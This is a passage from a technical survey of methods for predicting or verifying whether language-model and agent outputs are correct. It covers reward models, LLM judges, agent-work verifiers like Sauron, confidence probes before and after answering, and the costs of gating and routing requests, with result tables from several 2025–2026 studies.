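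Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that scores the whole solution once with one that scores it after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but became more accurate, perhaps because it had to follow the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, which suggests that it often relied on rough patterns rather than a thorough check. Accuracy began to fall when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that gets a very high score.

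Researchers now call a model that scores whole answers an outcome reward model and one that scores individual steps a process reward model. A process reward model could reject the cookie solution at its first line, but training one requires a label for every step. Paying people to write these labels is expensive, so several teams have generated them automatically.

A much smaller verifier can use the activations that the subject model computes as it writes. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes one called LiLaVe. It takes the activations from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens of an answer, which gives 80 vectors. A set of decision trees estimates from each vector the probability that the answer is correct, and LiLaVe averages the 80 estimates.

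The table shows AUROCs for answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The two trained scorers are outcome reward models with 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | LiLaVe | Model rates its own answer | Token probabilities | Trained scorer A | Trained scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K-style, with extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
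| Competition mathematics | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe did about as well as the better scorer, even though it was trained on about 5,000 examples per benchmark and each scorer on more than 250,000. But the comparison somewhat favours LiLaVe, because it was trained on Llama's own answers to similar questions, while the scorers were trained on other models' answers.

Its AUROC also depended on how Llama generated the answers. In one GSM8K experiment, classifiers trained on answers generated at temperature 1.1 scored 0.79 on answers generated at temperature 0 and 0.91 on answers generated at 1.1. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that mistakes at high temperature are easier to detect.

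### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a language model to judge an answer without training it for the purpose. The model usually writes a critique and ends with a verdict. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in this role on mathematics, exam questions and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model judged answers from all 15, including its own.

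Judges accepted more of the right answers on easier problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty. One likely reason for the additional false rejects on harder problems is that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares the results. When the problem is hard, the judge's own solution is more likely to be wrong, so the judge rejects a right answer that disagrees with it.

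The solver's strength mainly affected false accepts. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to spot. A strong solver may make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, judges' average accuracy on right and wrong answers hardly improved with their ability, and in mathematics it levelled off at about 65%. When judging answers from the strongest solvers, GPT-4o was little better than the small Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most errors.

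These error rates determine how much an operator gains from a judge. Lu and colleagues measure this with "verifier gain":

gain = precision − solver accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. It estimates the improvement if the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. In the worked example, solver accuracy was 60% and precision was 87%, so the gain is 27 percentage points. If the false-accept rate rose from 20% to 83%, precision would fall to 62% and the gain to 2 points, although the verifier would still accept 90% of right answers.

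Lu and colleagues compared models judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Checking helped least when models judged their own answers and most when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were generally more accurate judges, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

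To find out whether similarity was responsible, the team used text embeddings to measure how similar two models' solutions were. The more similar they were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the models came from different families. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a judge tends to accept reasoning that resembles its own.

Strong reasoning models may also gain little from another round of self-checking because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

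Self-checking can lower accuracy if the model acts on its false rejects. When Piotrowski and colleagues asked Llama to correct all its answers, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points because the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. Asking for corrections only when LiLaVe gave a low score improved accuracy on all four sets of problems, though only slightly on two.

### Checking an agent's work

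An agent's final message may contain little of the evidence needed to judge its work. Suppose a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. The saved report lists $1,147 in Amazon spending, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. To catch the error, a verifier has to compare the report with the log of the agent's actions.

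*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron for this kind of task. One language model searches the final files and the log for evidence and proposes claims about what it finds. A separate component checks each claim against its cited source and rejects any that the source doesn't support. Sauron can use only the claims that pass to mark a requirement as met or unmet.

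The team compared Sauron with four existing verifiers on 100 personal-assistant tasks, which had 2,586 requirements that people had marked as met or unmet. All five used the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main measure was F1, which balances precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here recall is the share of unmet requirements that the verifier catches, so false accepts lower it. Precision is the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right, so false rejects lower it.

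In a second test, the researchers planted failures in other runs of the same kind and paired each with a clean version.

| Verifier | Evidence besides the agent's reply | F1 | Planted failures caught | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and log | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
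| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and log | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |

About 30% of the requirements were unmet, so a verifier that marked every requirement as unmet would have had an F1 of about 0.46. Agent-as-a-Judge, which was designed for code-generation tasks, did only slightly better despite having access to all the evidence. Access still mattered, because Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when the researchers withheld the log. Removing the check on claims lowered it by 0.03.

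Gandalf and Archipelago did almost as well as Sauron on the ordinary tasks but barely distinguished planted failures from clean runs. Many of those failures were visible only in the log. When Sanayei and colleagues gave Gandalf the full log, it caught 74% with 7% false alarms. It still did badly when an action had failed to change anything, which a verifier can detect only by comparing the log with the final state.

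Sauron's judgments differed from the human labels on 65 requirements, or 2.5%. In 48 of these, it applied the requirement more strictly than people did, so most of its remaining errors were false rejects, if the human labels are taken as correct.

All these tasks came from one agent in one field, and other failures may be much harder to find. On TRAIL, a collection of real errors in agents' logs, Sauron located 73% of the errors in general-assistant tasks and 43% in software tasks. It identified both the location and the type in 44% and 10% of cases, respectively. It did better than the two verifiers it was compared with, but these scores are far below its F1 of 0.96 on the personal-assistant tasks.

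### Similar scores, different errors

Two judges with similar accuracy may fail on different answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models judged whether research reports and coding agents' logs met individual requirements, 2,458 in all. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding logs, at 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% respectively against the final labels.

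These two models and Claude Opus 4.7 were within about 4.5 points of each other on both kinds of work, but their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding logs. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, which leads to false rejects. The other two sometimes overlooked missing steps, which leads to false accepts. On reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was the strict one, so it may not be possible to predict which way a judge will err on one kind of work from its record on another.

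Combining judges can help because their errors differ, but the result depends on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose two judges each have false-accept and false-reject rates of 10%, and their errors are independent. If the operator releases an answer only when both accept it, the false-accept rate falls to 1%, but the false-reject rate rises to 19%. If one acceptance is enough, the false-accept rate is 19% and the false-reject rate is 1%. The benefit is smaller when the judges make the same mistakes.

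Asking one judge several times is less useful. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over three to five verdicts from the same model improved accuracy, especially on coding logs, but more votes added little. Voting can remove random variation between verdicts, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time. When one call asked for verdicts on four or five requirements, every model they tested lost accuracy on coding logs, often by more than ten points.

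A verifier's score also depends on which wrong answers the test includes. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, had models judge statements about videos. In one video, some jars are partly hidden when a phone first appears. One false statement was that the phone never appears, and another was that the jars are fully visible at that moment. A model can reject the first by spotting the phone, but it has to check the jars to reject the second.

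The verifier that Weng and Huang chose for its accuracy on the first kind of false statement was 8.9 percentage points less accurate on the second kind than a verifier chosen for its accuracy on that kind. Most of a model's errors in answering questions about the videos were of the second kind. A developer who tests a code verifier only on programs that crash could make the same mistake, because the faulty booking program runs without crashing and returns a plausible date.

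## How much does seeing the answer improve the prediction?

When researchers estimate a model's correctness on the same questions before and after it answers, the later estimate is usually better. The gain in AUROC ranges from almost nothing on some exam and logic questions to 0.32 on scientific programming, and in one case the earlier estimate did better. Most of these studies compare two versions of an estimate that takes little compute, such as the model's stated confidence before and after it answers. None of the estimators runs code or looks up a fact, so seeing the answer could help a verifier with unit tests or an encyclopedia much more.

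### What models say before they answer

Moran and Whiting tested whether a model's advance confidence reflects its own abilities or a general sense of which questions are hard. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), they asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question. The questions came from six benchmarks:

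- SQuAD, which asks about facts from encyclopedia articles (the team withheld the articles)
- MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam used in PredictaBoard
- LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks
- MATH and the harder Omni-MATH, two sets of competition mathematics
- SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems.

Two models can rank questions by difficulty in the same order and still give different replies, because one has a lower threshold for answering yes. For example, if model A answers yes to the easiest 70% of questions and model B to the easiest 40%, their replies differ on 30% of the questions. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how similar the underlying rankings are after allowing for different thresholds.

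On SQuAD, a single shared scale of difficulty explained about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. One scale also dominated on the exam and legal questions, but less strongly. The pattern was less clear for mathematics and code, where the statistic's assumptions did not hold.

The team then tested whether, when two models disagreed, the one that answered yes was more likely to succeed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. The average was only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, and the relation disappeared among pairs of models with similar accuracy.

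MATH was an apparent exception, with an average of 0.072 that persisted among equally accurate models. Many reasoning models had solved the problem while considering whether they could, so their advance estimate was partly a check on a draft answer. When both models in a pair were reasoning models, the relation was not statistically significant.

Even the models' shared estimate of difficulty was accurate mainly at the extremes. On SQuAD, their common confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale for their actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all models succeeded, nearly all failed, or nearly all gave the same reply.

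### What simple features of the answer add

For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting also chose a model with typical accuracy and confidence (two for SQuAD) and tried to predict which of its answers were correct. They asked the model 20 times whether it could answer each question, and used the share of yes replies as the model's own estimate. The consensus is the share of all the models that said yes. The last two columns come from logistic regressions, one using 19 features of the question and the other adding 21 features of the answer. All figures are AUROCs.

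| Benchmark | Subject model | Own estimate | Consensus | Question features | Question and answer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.858 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.754 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.756 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.766 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.579 |
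| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.582 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.657 |

Adding the answer raised AUROC by 0.315 on SciCode but by only 0.022 on MMLU-Pro. The answer features are counts of things like sentences, digits, arithmetic operators, negations and hedging words such as "maybe". They don't measure whether the answer is right. This classifier would give nearly the same score to a working version of the booking program and a broken one that differed only in the line that sets the end date.

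The gains are large partly because the question features are so weak. On MATH and Omni-MATH, the consensus predicted validity in advance almost as well as the classifier that used the answer, and on SQuAD it did much better than that classifier. The answer features clearly beat every advance estimate only on SciCode.

On LegalBench and MMLU-Pro, the best predictions came from a classifier that used the question and the text the model wrote when asked, before answering, whether it could answer. It scored 0.788 and 0.706 respectively, higher than the classifier that used the answer. The text therefore contained signs of likely failure that the model's yes-or-no reply didn't reflect.

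On SciCode, adding the features of that text to those of the answer lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.731. With 61 features and only 421 problems, the classifier probably overfitted. The comparison between benchmarks is also uncertain because the subject model was Llama on SciCode and GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

### Asking the same model twice

A more direct comparison is to ask one model for its chance of success before it answers, and again when it can see its answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first prompt included an instruction not to solve the problem. All models ran at temperature zero. The table gives the AUROC of the stated percentages.

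| Model | Facts, before | Facts, after | Logic, before | Logic, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models (average) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The two closed models' average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.61 to 0.77 when they saw the answer. Nearly all of that gain came from Claude, whose estimates before seeing it were no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.03, about the same as the open models, so the average is a poor guide to how much a typical model would gain.

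On logic, Claude's estimate was better before answering than after. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) reports the same AUROCs for both closed models, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It adds that the logic test used 400 puzzles and that the 95% confidence intervals for Claude's two scores overlap slightly, at 0.71 to 0.82 before answering and 0.65 to 0.74 after.

Claude's Brier score on these puzzles worsened from 0.316 to 0.456. Both sets of estimates were poor as probabilities, since always stating the model's average accuracy never scores worse than 0.25. Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) on logic rose from 0.34 to 0.47 in *Beyond Calibration* but fell from 0.34 to 0.27 in the earlier paper.

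The model may have become more confident in its conclusion after writing a long chain of deductions that looked sound, even if one of them was wrong. Kale also found that models' confidence stayed high after they gave hallucinated answers. This fits evidence from Lu and colleagues that models gain least from checking their own work.

### Training an early probe to imitate a late one

Kale also trained one probe on the open models' activations from before the answer and a second on those from after it. Both learned from labels marking each answer right or wrong. A third probe used only the activations from before the answer, but learned to reproduce the second probe's scores instead of the labels.

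| Questions | Early probe | Early probe trained on late scores | Late probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Going by these average AUROCs, the imitating probe recovered 58% of the gap on facts, 72% on logic and 53% on maths. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, and doesn't explain the difference. It could arise if Kale calculated a percentage for each model and then averaged them.

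The late probe's scores probably help because they carry more information than pass/fail labels. Suppose two booking programs both pass their tests, and the late probe gives one a score of 0.95 and the other 0.55. Both requests get the same label, but the lower score suggests that the model nearly failed on the second one, so the early probe can learn to give lower scores to similar requests.

The imitating probe did better than the ordinary early probe, so the ordinary probe had not extracted everything useful from the prompt's activations. Some of the measured gap between early and late estimates therefore comes from imperfect training, and a better-trained input-only predictor could close that part.

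The imitating probe had lower calibration error than an ordinary early probe even when both were trained on just 25 examples. But the late probe that supplied the scores it imitated was trained on the full training set, so an operator would need many more than 25 graded answers. The advantage carried over to new datasets of the same type, at least with 500 training examples, but not reliably from one type to another (facts, logic and mathematics).

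### Training the model to state its confidence

Finlay and colleagues used CALIBER to train a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence both before and after answering. They also trained several versions of the same model to state it only once, and tested them all on 1,000 mathematics problems. The version that stated its confidence before reasoning had an AUROC of 0.681. Three versions that stated it after answering had AUROCs of 0.753, 0.780 and 0.793, and CALIBER's final estimate had 0.806. Each version, including CALIBER, answered between 78% and 80% of the problems correctly.

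CALIBER gives an example of a model lowering its confidence after working through a problem. The task was to find how many people each patient infects per round if one person starts with the flu and 196 people have it after two rounds. The model began with 80% confidence and wrote 1 + x + x² = 196, which left out the people the first patient infects in the second round. This equation gave about 13.5, but the answer had to be a whole number, so the model guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 30%. The correct equation is (1 + x)² = 196, which gives 13.

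The gain was even larger on TriviaQA, where the advance version scored 0.606 and the three later versions scored 0.789 to 0.840. For example, CALIBER's 7-billion-parameter model first estimated a 20% chance that it would correctly answer whose secretary Della Street was. Its reasoning then mentioned the fictional lawyer Perry Mason, and its estimate rose to 90%.

Success on trivia may still be predictable from the question. All these versions had learned to state confidence only on mathematics problems, and the advance estimate transferred poorly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes, which were trained on trivia, averaged 0.78 before the answer was generated, though on different models.

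With a 30-billion-parameter model, the advance version scored 0.508 on the mathematics problems, while the later versions scored 0.787 to 0.811. The low score may reflect a training failure. The advance version's confidence values fell into only one or two of the ten groups used to compute ECE, so it was close to a constant predictor. This also explains why its ECE of 0.023 looked excellent.

CALIBER's advance estimates had collapsed in the same way until Finlay and colleagues added a warm-up stage that trained only those estimates. The advance-only version had no warm-up. Unlike the method it was based on, it also didn't limit the confidence reward to the tokens that state the confidence.

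A warm-up might not have been enough. CALIBER had one, but the average stated confidence of its 30-billion-parameter model before answering was still 94% on problems it went on to solve and 91% on those it failed. A probe or an external assessor might still have predicted the larger model's success.

### The same answers, scored before and after

Finlay and colleagues trained each version of their model separately, so the versions didn't all produce the same answers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late estimates on identical answers. Its method, CoCal, trains a small neural network on a language model's activations while the language model is learning to solve mathematics problems. An automatic check marks each answer, and the small network learns to predict those marks.

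The late version uses activations from the whole answer, and the early version uses activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests and five factual tests for Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.785 | 0.884 | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| Facts | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.268 | 0.104 |

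Seeing the answer improved ranking slightly more on mathematics, but it improved calibration far more on factual questions. Both networks were trained only on mathematics, so the factual results again reflect how well the networks transfer to an unfamiliar subject as well as the value of seeing the answer.

On the four smallest mathematics tests, the model answered each question ten times. Part of the improvement from seeing the answer on these tests comes from telling right and wrong answers to the same question apart, which no predictor that sees only the input can do.

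Ni and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer. The early network was trained to predict the share of eight answers that were correct, while the late network was trained to predict that same share for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The two networks also got their training activations in different ways.

### Predicting from part of an answer

A monitor that predicts failure from the first few lines of an answer could stop the model early. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on activations from different points in the reasoning of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used three sets of mathematics problems and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

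| Model and problems | None of the answer | Half | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 60.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama, school | 69.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, school | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

In most cases, seeing the first half of the answer improved the prediction only slightly. Each test set had 1,000 answers, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The largest improvement came from seeing the last tenth of Mistral's algebra answers. Many of its wrong answers included a statement that the options in the question seemed mistaken, which even a classifier using only the text could detect.

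A model's success can be predictable before it has worked out the answer, perhaps because the problem is recognisably easy or hard. When Afzal and colleagues stopped Llama halfway through each of 100 olympiad problems and asked for the answer, it gave the same one it would have reached by continuing in only 28 cases. The flat results therefore don't show that the model had already settled on its answer.

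A partial response can also contain the final answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times on each token. The model answered synthetic logic problems with "true", "false" or "unknown". Early versions of the study cut each response just before the line giving the final answer. A later audit found that 56% of the usable responses had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe might have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

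The new test stopped after 48 tokens and excluded responses that had already stated an answer, which gave the AUROC of 0.758 mentioned earlier. The original labels were also a problem because they used the last answer the model gave, and the model often kept writing after it had answered. Relabelling each response by its first final answer left the probe's AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.777, but the AUROC of a text classifier that had matched the probe fell from 0.770 to 0.523.

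That drop might suggest the activations held information missing from the text, but a second set of 1,164 questions didn't confirm this. On those questions, a text classifier again did about as well as the probe. A baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, had an AUROC of 0.681. Adding the activations raised it to 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109.

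The best evidence that seeing the opening of an answer improves the prediction comes from comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. An input-only predictor would score 50% on this test. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with a confidence interval from 64% to 83%. It succeeded mainly when the wrong answer would reach its conclusion sooner, so it may have detected signs of an early conclusion. On GSM8K word problems, it scored the right answer higher in only 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

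### The gain by type of task

The table shows the change in AUROC from before the answer to after it. The columns cover Moran and Whiting's surface features, Kale's stated confidence (GPT-5.4 first, then Claude), Kale's open-model probes, CoCal, and Finlay and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter versions that state their confidence once. A dash means the study had no such test.

| Task | Surface features | Stated confidence | Probes | CoCal | Trained to state confidence |
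|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | +0.05 to +0.08 | +0.04, +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.10 to +0.23 |
| Exam questions | +0.02 | – | – | – | +0.05 to +0.07 |
| Legal reasoning | +0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| Logic | – | +0.01, −0.07 | +0.09 | – | – |
| Mathematics | +0.12 to +0.19 | +0.03, +0.29 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.07 to +0.11 |
| Code | +0.32 | – | – | – | – |

Seeing the answer usually improves the prediction only a little for factual recall, and tends to help more for long reasoning and code. Whether a model answers a factual question correctly depends mostly on whether it has already learned the fact. The answer is often just a name or a year, which gives few signs of whether it is correct.

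In a long solution, much more can go wrong after the model starts writing. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution is correct 54% of the time. Before the model answers, the best possible estimate of its chance of being right is therefore 54%. An estimator that reads the answer can look for a failed step, and mistakes often leave visible signs, such as a fraction where the answer should be a whole number. The theoretical limit derived earlier implies that reading the answer helps most when answers to the same prompt differ in how likely they are to be right.

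The pattern has two exceptions. The first is the large gains on recall in the last column. Those models learned to state their confidence from mathematics alone, which seems to have hurt the advance estimate most. The second is Kale's probe experiment, where mathematics gained less than facts or logic. The late probe there was weak, with an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.884 for CoCal on different mathematics tests. Kale's probes learned from about 1,000 answers per dataset, while CoCal drew on about 246,000, so Kale's late probe may have been too poorly trained to use much of the evidence in the answers.

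The figure for code comes from one model and 421 problems, and from features that never test whether a program works.

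## What does each approach cost?

A verifier needs an answer to check, so the operator pays for every answer, including those that the verifier rejects. If c_g is the average cost of generating an answer and c_v is the average cost of checking it, each request costs

c_g + c_v.

An input-only predictor can work as a gate in front of the model. The operator then runs the model only on requests that score above a threshold. If c_a is the cost of one prediction and r is the share of requests that the gate rejects, the average cost per request becomes

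c_a + (1 − r)(c_g + c_v).

The gate lowers the bill if c_a is less than r(c_g + c_v), the average amount it saves on rejected requests.

### When a gate pays

Some of the rejected requests would have produced good answers. Let m be the share of all requests that the model would have answered correctly but the gate rejects, and let v be the value of a correct answer. The gate pays if

r(c_g + c_v) > c_a + mv.

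Suppose the model would succeed on 600 of 1,000 requests, and the gate rejects 46% of the requests that would fail and 1.5% of those that would succeed, close to the results of the spreadsheet assessor described earlier. The gate then rejects 184 failures and 9 successes, which saves 193 runs. The model answers 591 of the remaining 807 requests correctly, so its accuracy on the requests it handles rises from 60% to 73%.

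If predictions cost almost nothing, this gate saves more than it loses as long as a good answer is worth less than about 21 times the cost of generating and checking an answer (193 / 9). Many useful answers are worth more than that. For example, if generating and checking an answer costs 1 cent and a good answer is worth 50 cents, the gate saves $1.93 but loses $4.50 worth of good answers.

That calculation assumes the verifier catches every failure, but the verifier in the earlier example accepts 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. It would have released about 37 of the 184 failures and 8 of the 9 good answers. If each wrong answer does 50 cents of harm, the gate prevents $18.40 of harm and is worth about $16 overall. Most of its value then comes from stopping errors the verifier would have missed. The benefit is smaller if the verifier is unusually good at catching the failures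 that the gate removes.

The gate saves more runs when the model can retry. Suppose the operator allows up to eight attempts per request, stopping once a perfect verifier accepts an answer. In the extreme case where the model always succeeds on 600 requests and never on the other 400, those 400 use 3,200 of the 3,800 runs. The gate then saves 1,481 runs, or 39% of the total, compared with 19% when each request gets a single run.

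### How long each estimate takes

Ni and colleagues timed the early and late versions of CoCal on one Nvidia B200 processor, using Qwen3-8B and eight questions from each of five mathematics tests. The early version took 25 to 44 milliseconds on average, depending on the test, and the late version took 58 to 230 seconds.

The late estimate takes longer, and the model spends nearly all of that time writing the answer. Once the activations are available, the small network produces its estimate in about 0.2 milliseconds. If the operator is going to run the model anyway, the late estimate adds almost no delay. The early estimate saves time when a low score leads the operator to refuse the request, look up more information or choose another model.

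These timings also make the difference in computation look larger than it is, because the model handled one question at a time. When Ni and colleagues ran 500 problems on a faster server, up to 64 at once, it averaged 0.37 seconds per answer. That figure is the total time divided by the number of answers, so an individual user would wait longer.

The early timing includes the model's pass over the prompt, which any pre-answer probe needs. If the request passes the gate, the model can store the results of that pass and continue from them. If the gate rejects the request, the model has processed the prompt but doesn't generate an answer. Processing the prompt usually takes less compute than generating the answer, although an agent's prompt may include many long files. A predictor that puts the question into a different prompt, or uses a fine-tuned copy of the model, needs a separate pass even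 for accepted requests.

An external assessor works without running the subject model, so the operator can reject a request before it reaches the model, or estimate how ten different models would do on it. The cost depends on which features the assessor uses. Counting words or computing an embedding costs little, but the ADeLe method has GPT-4o rate each request on 18 scales, which could cost more than an answer from a small model.

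### What verifiers cost to run

Unit tests are usually cheap to run once written, but checking an agent's work with a language model can cost several dollars. In their October 2026 study of personal-assistant tasks, Sanayei and colleagues recorded the model charges for checking 100 agent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run had about 26 requirements.

| Verifier | Cost per agent run | F1 |
|---|---|---|
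| Sauron | $2.98 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | $3.88 | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | $20.58 | 0.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | $2.35 | 0.52 |
| Autorubric | $0.76 | 0.65 |

Archipelago cost five times as much as Gandalf even though it read fewer tokens, probably because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. In the test with planted failures, such text made up 90% of Gandalf's input but only 16% of Archipelago's.

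The choice of underlying model makes an even larger difference. With the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, Sauron cost 8 cents per run instead of $2.98, and its F1 fell only from 0.96 to 0.91. But it wrongly accepted 63 unmet requirements, up from 21. The expensive model may still be worth its price to an operator who mainly wants to avoid false accepts.

Sauron limits its costs by retrieving only the parts of the log it needs and by investigating related requirements together. Giving the model the whole log tripled the cost and raised F1 by just 0.01. Investigating each requirement separately raised the cost by 63% without improving accuracy. These savings shrink when the verifier has to look for any kind of error, because it may have to read the entire log to rule one out. On TRAIL, the collection of real agent errors, Sauron cost $5.68 per log, about twice as much as either alternative.

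Sanayei and colleagues don't report what the agent cost to run, so their figures give c_v but not c_g. At $2.98 per check, the gate in the example would save about $575 on verification alone for every 1,000 requests, and few predictors would cost nearly that much to run.

### When more checking doesn't help

An operator can also use more compute on each verdict, for example by asking the verifier to judge the same answer several times. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mid-Harness* with an agent that works through a command line. At each step, an open model with 9 billion parameters proposed eight possible next actions, and a verifier chose one to carry out. Without a verifier, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of its runs on 98 tasks.

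The same 9-billion-parameter model also served as the verifier, without further training, in three different ways.

| How the verifier judged the eight actions | Verifier output per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 600 tokens | 51.0% |
| One at a time | 7,000 tokens | 52.4% |
| In pairs | 125,700 tokens | 54.8% |

Judging in pairs produced about 200 times as much text as judging all eight at once, but raised the success rate by less than four percentage points. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged all eight at once, the success rate was 68.0%. Using a more capable verifier therefore helped far more than using a longer process with a weak one, though GPT-5.6 Sol also costs more.

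Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small verifier on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, which raised the success rate to 57.1%. Asking this verifier for five judgments on each pair instead of one increased its output fivefold, but the success rate fell to 53.4%. For the untrained verifier, a method called rubric scaling more than doubled the output and raised the success rate only from 54.8% to 55.1%. Letting the untrained verifier reason at length before each judgment improved the result but increased the output nearly fivefold.

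With only 98 tasks, the fall to 53.4% could be due to chance. The fine-tuned verifier gained 7.1 points over no verifier (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 12.9). The results show that extra computation doesn't reliably help, but not that it does harm.

Shorter verdicts sometimes worked just as well. When the untrained verifier gave only a one-letter preference for each pair, the success rate rose slightly, to 56.1%, and the estimated cost of a run fell by 21%, from 17.4 to 13.8 cents. Cost fell less than total output, which dropped by 63%, because the verifier still had to read the task, the history and both actions for every comparison. With models of 4 and 27 billion parameters, one-letter verdicts lowered success by 1 to 3 points.

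Even so, checking actions can use fewer tokens than repeating the whole task. Running the agent five times and choosing the best-looking run also gave a success rate of 57.1%, but it used about three times as many tokens as the fine-tuned verifier.

### Choosing between a cheaper and a stronger model

The operator can send a low-scoring request to a stronger model instead of refusing it. This is called routing. Users may then still get the 9 good answers that the gate blocked, though at a higher price.

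*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a small model can decide for itself when to pass a request to a larger model. Before answering, the small model predicts whether a language model acting as a judge would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". It would then answer the request if the predicted grade is good and otherwise pass it on.

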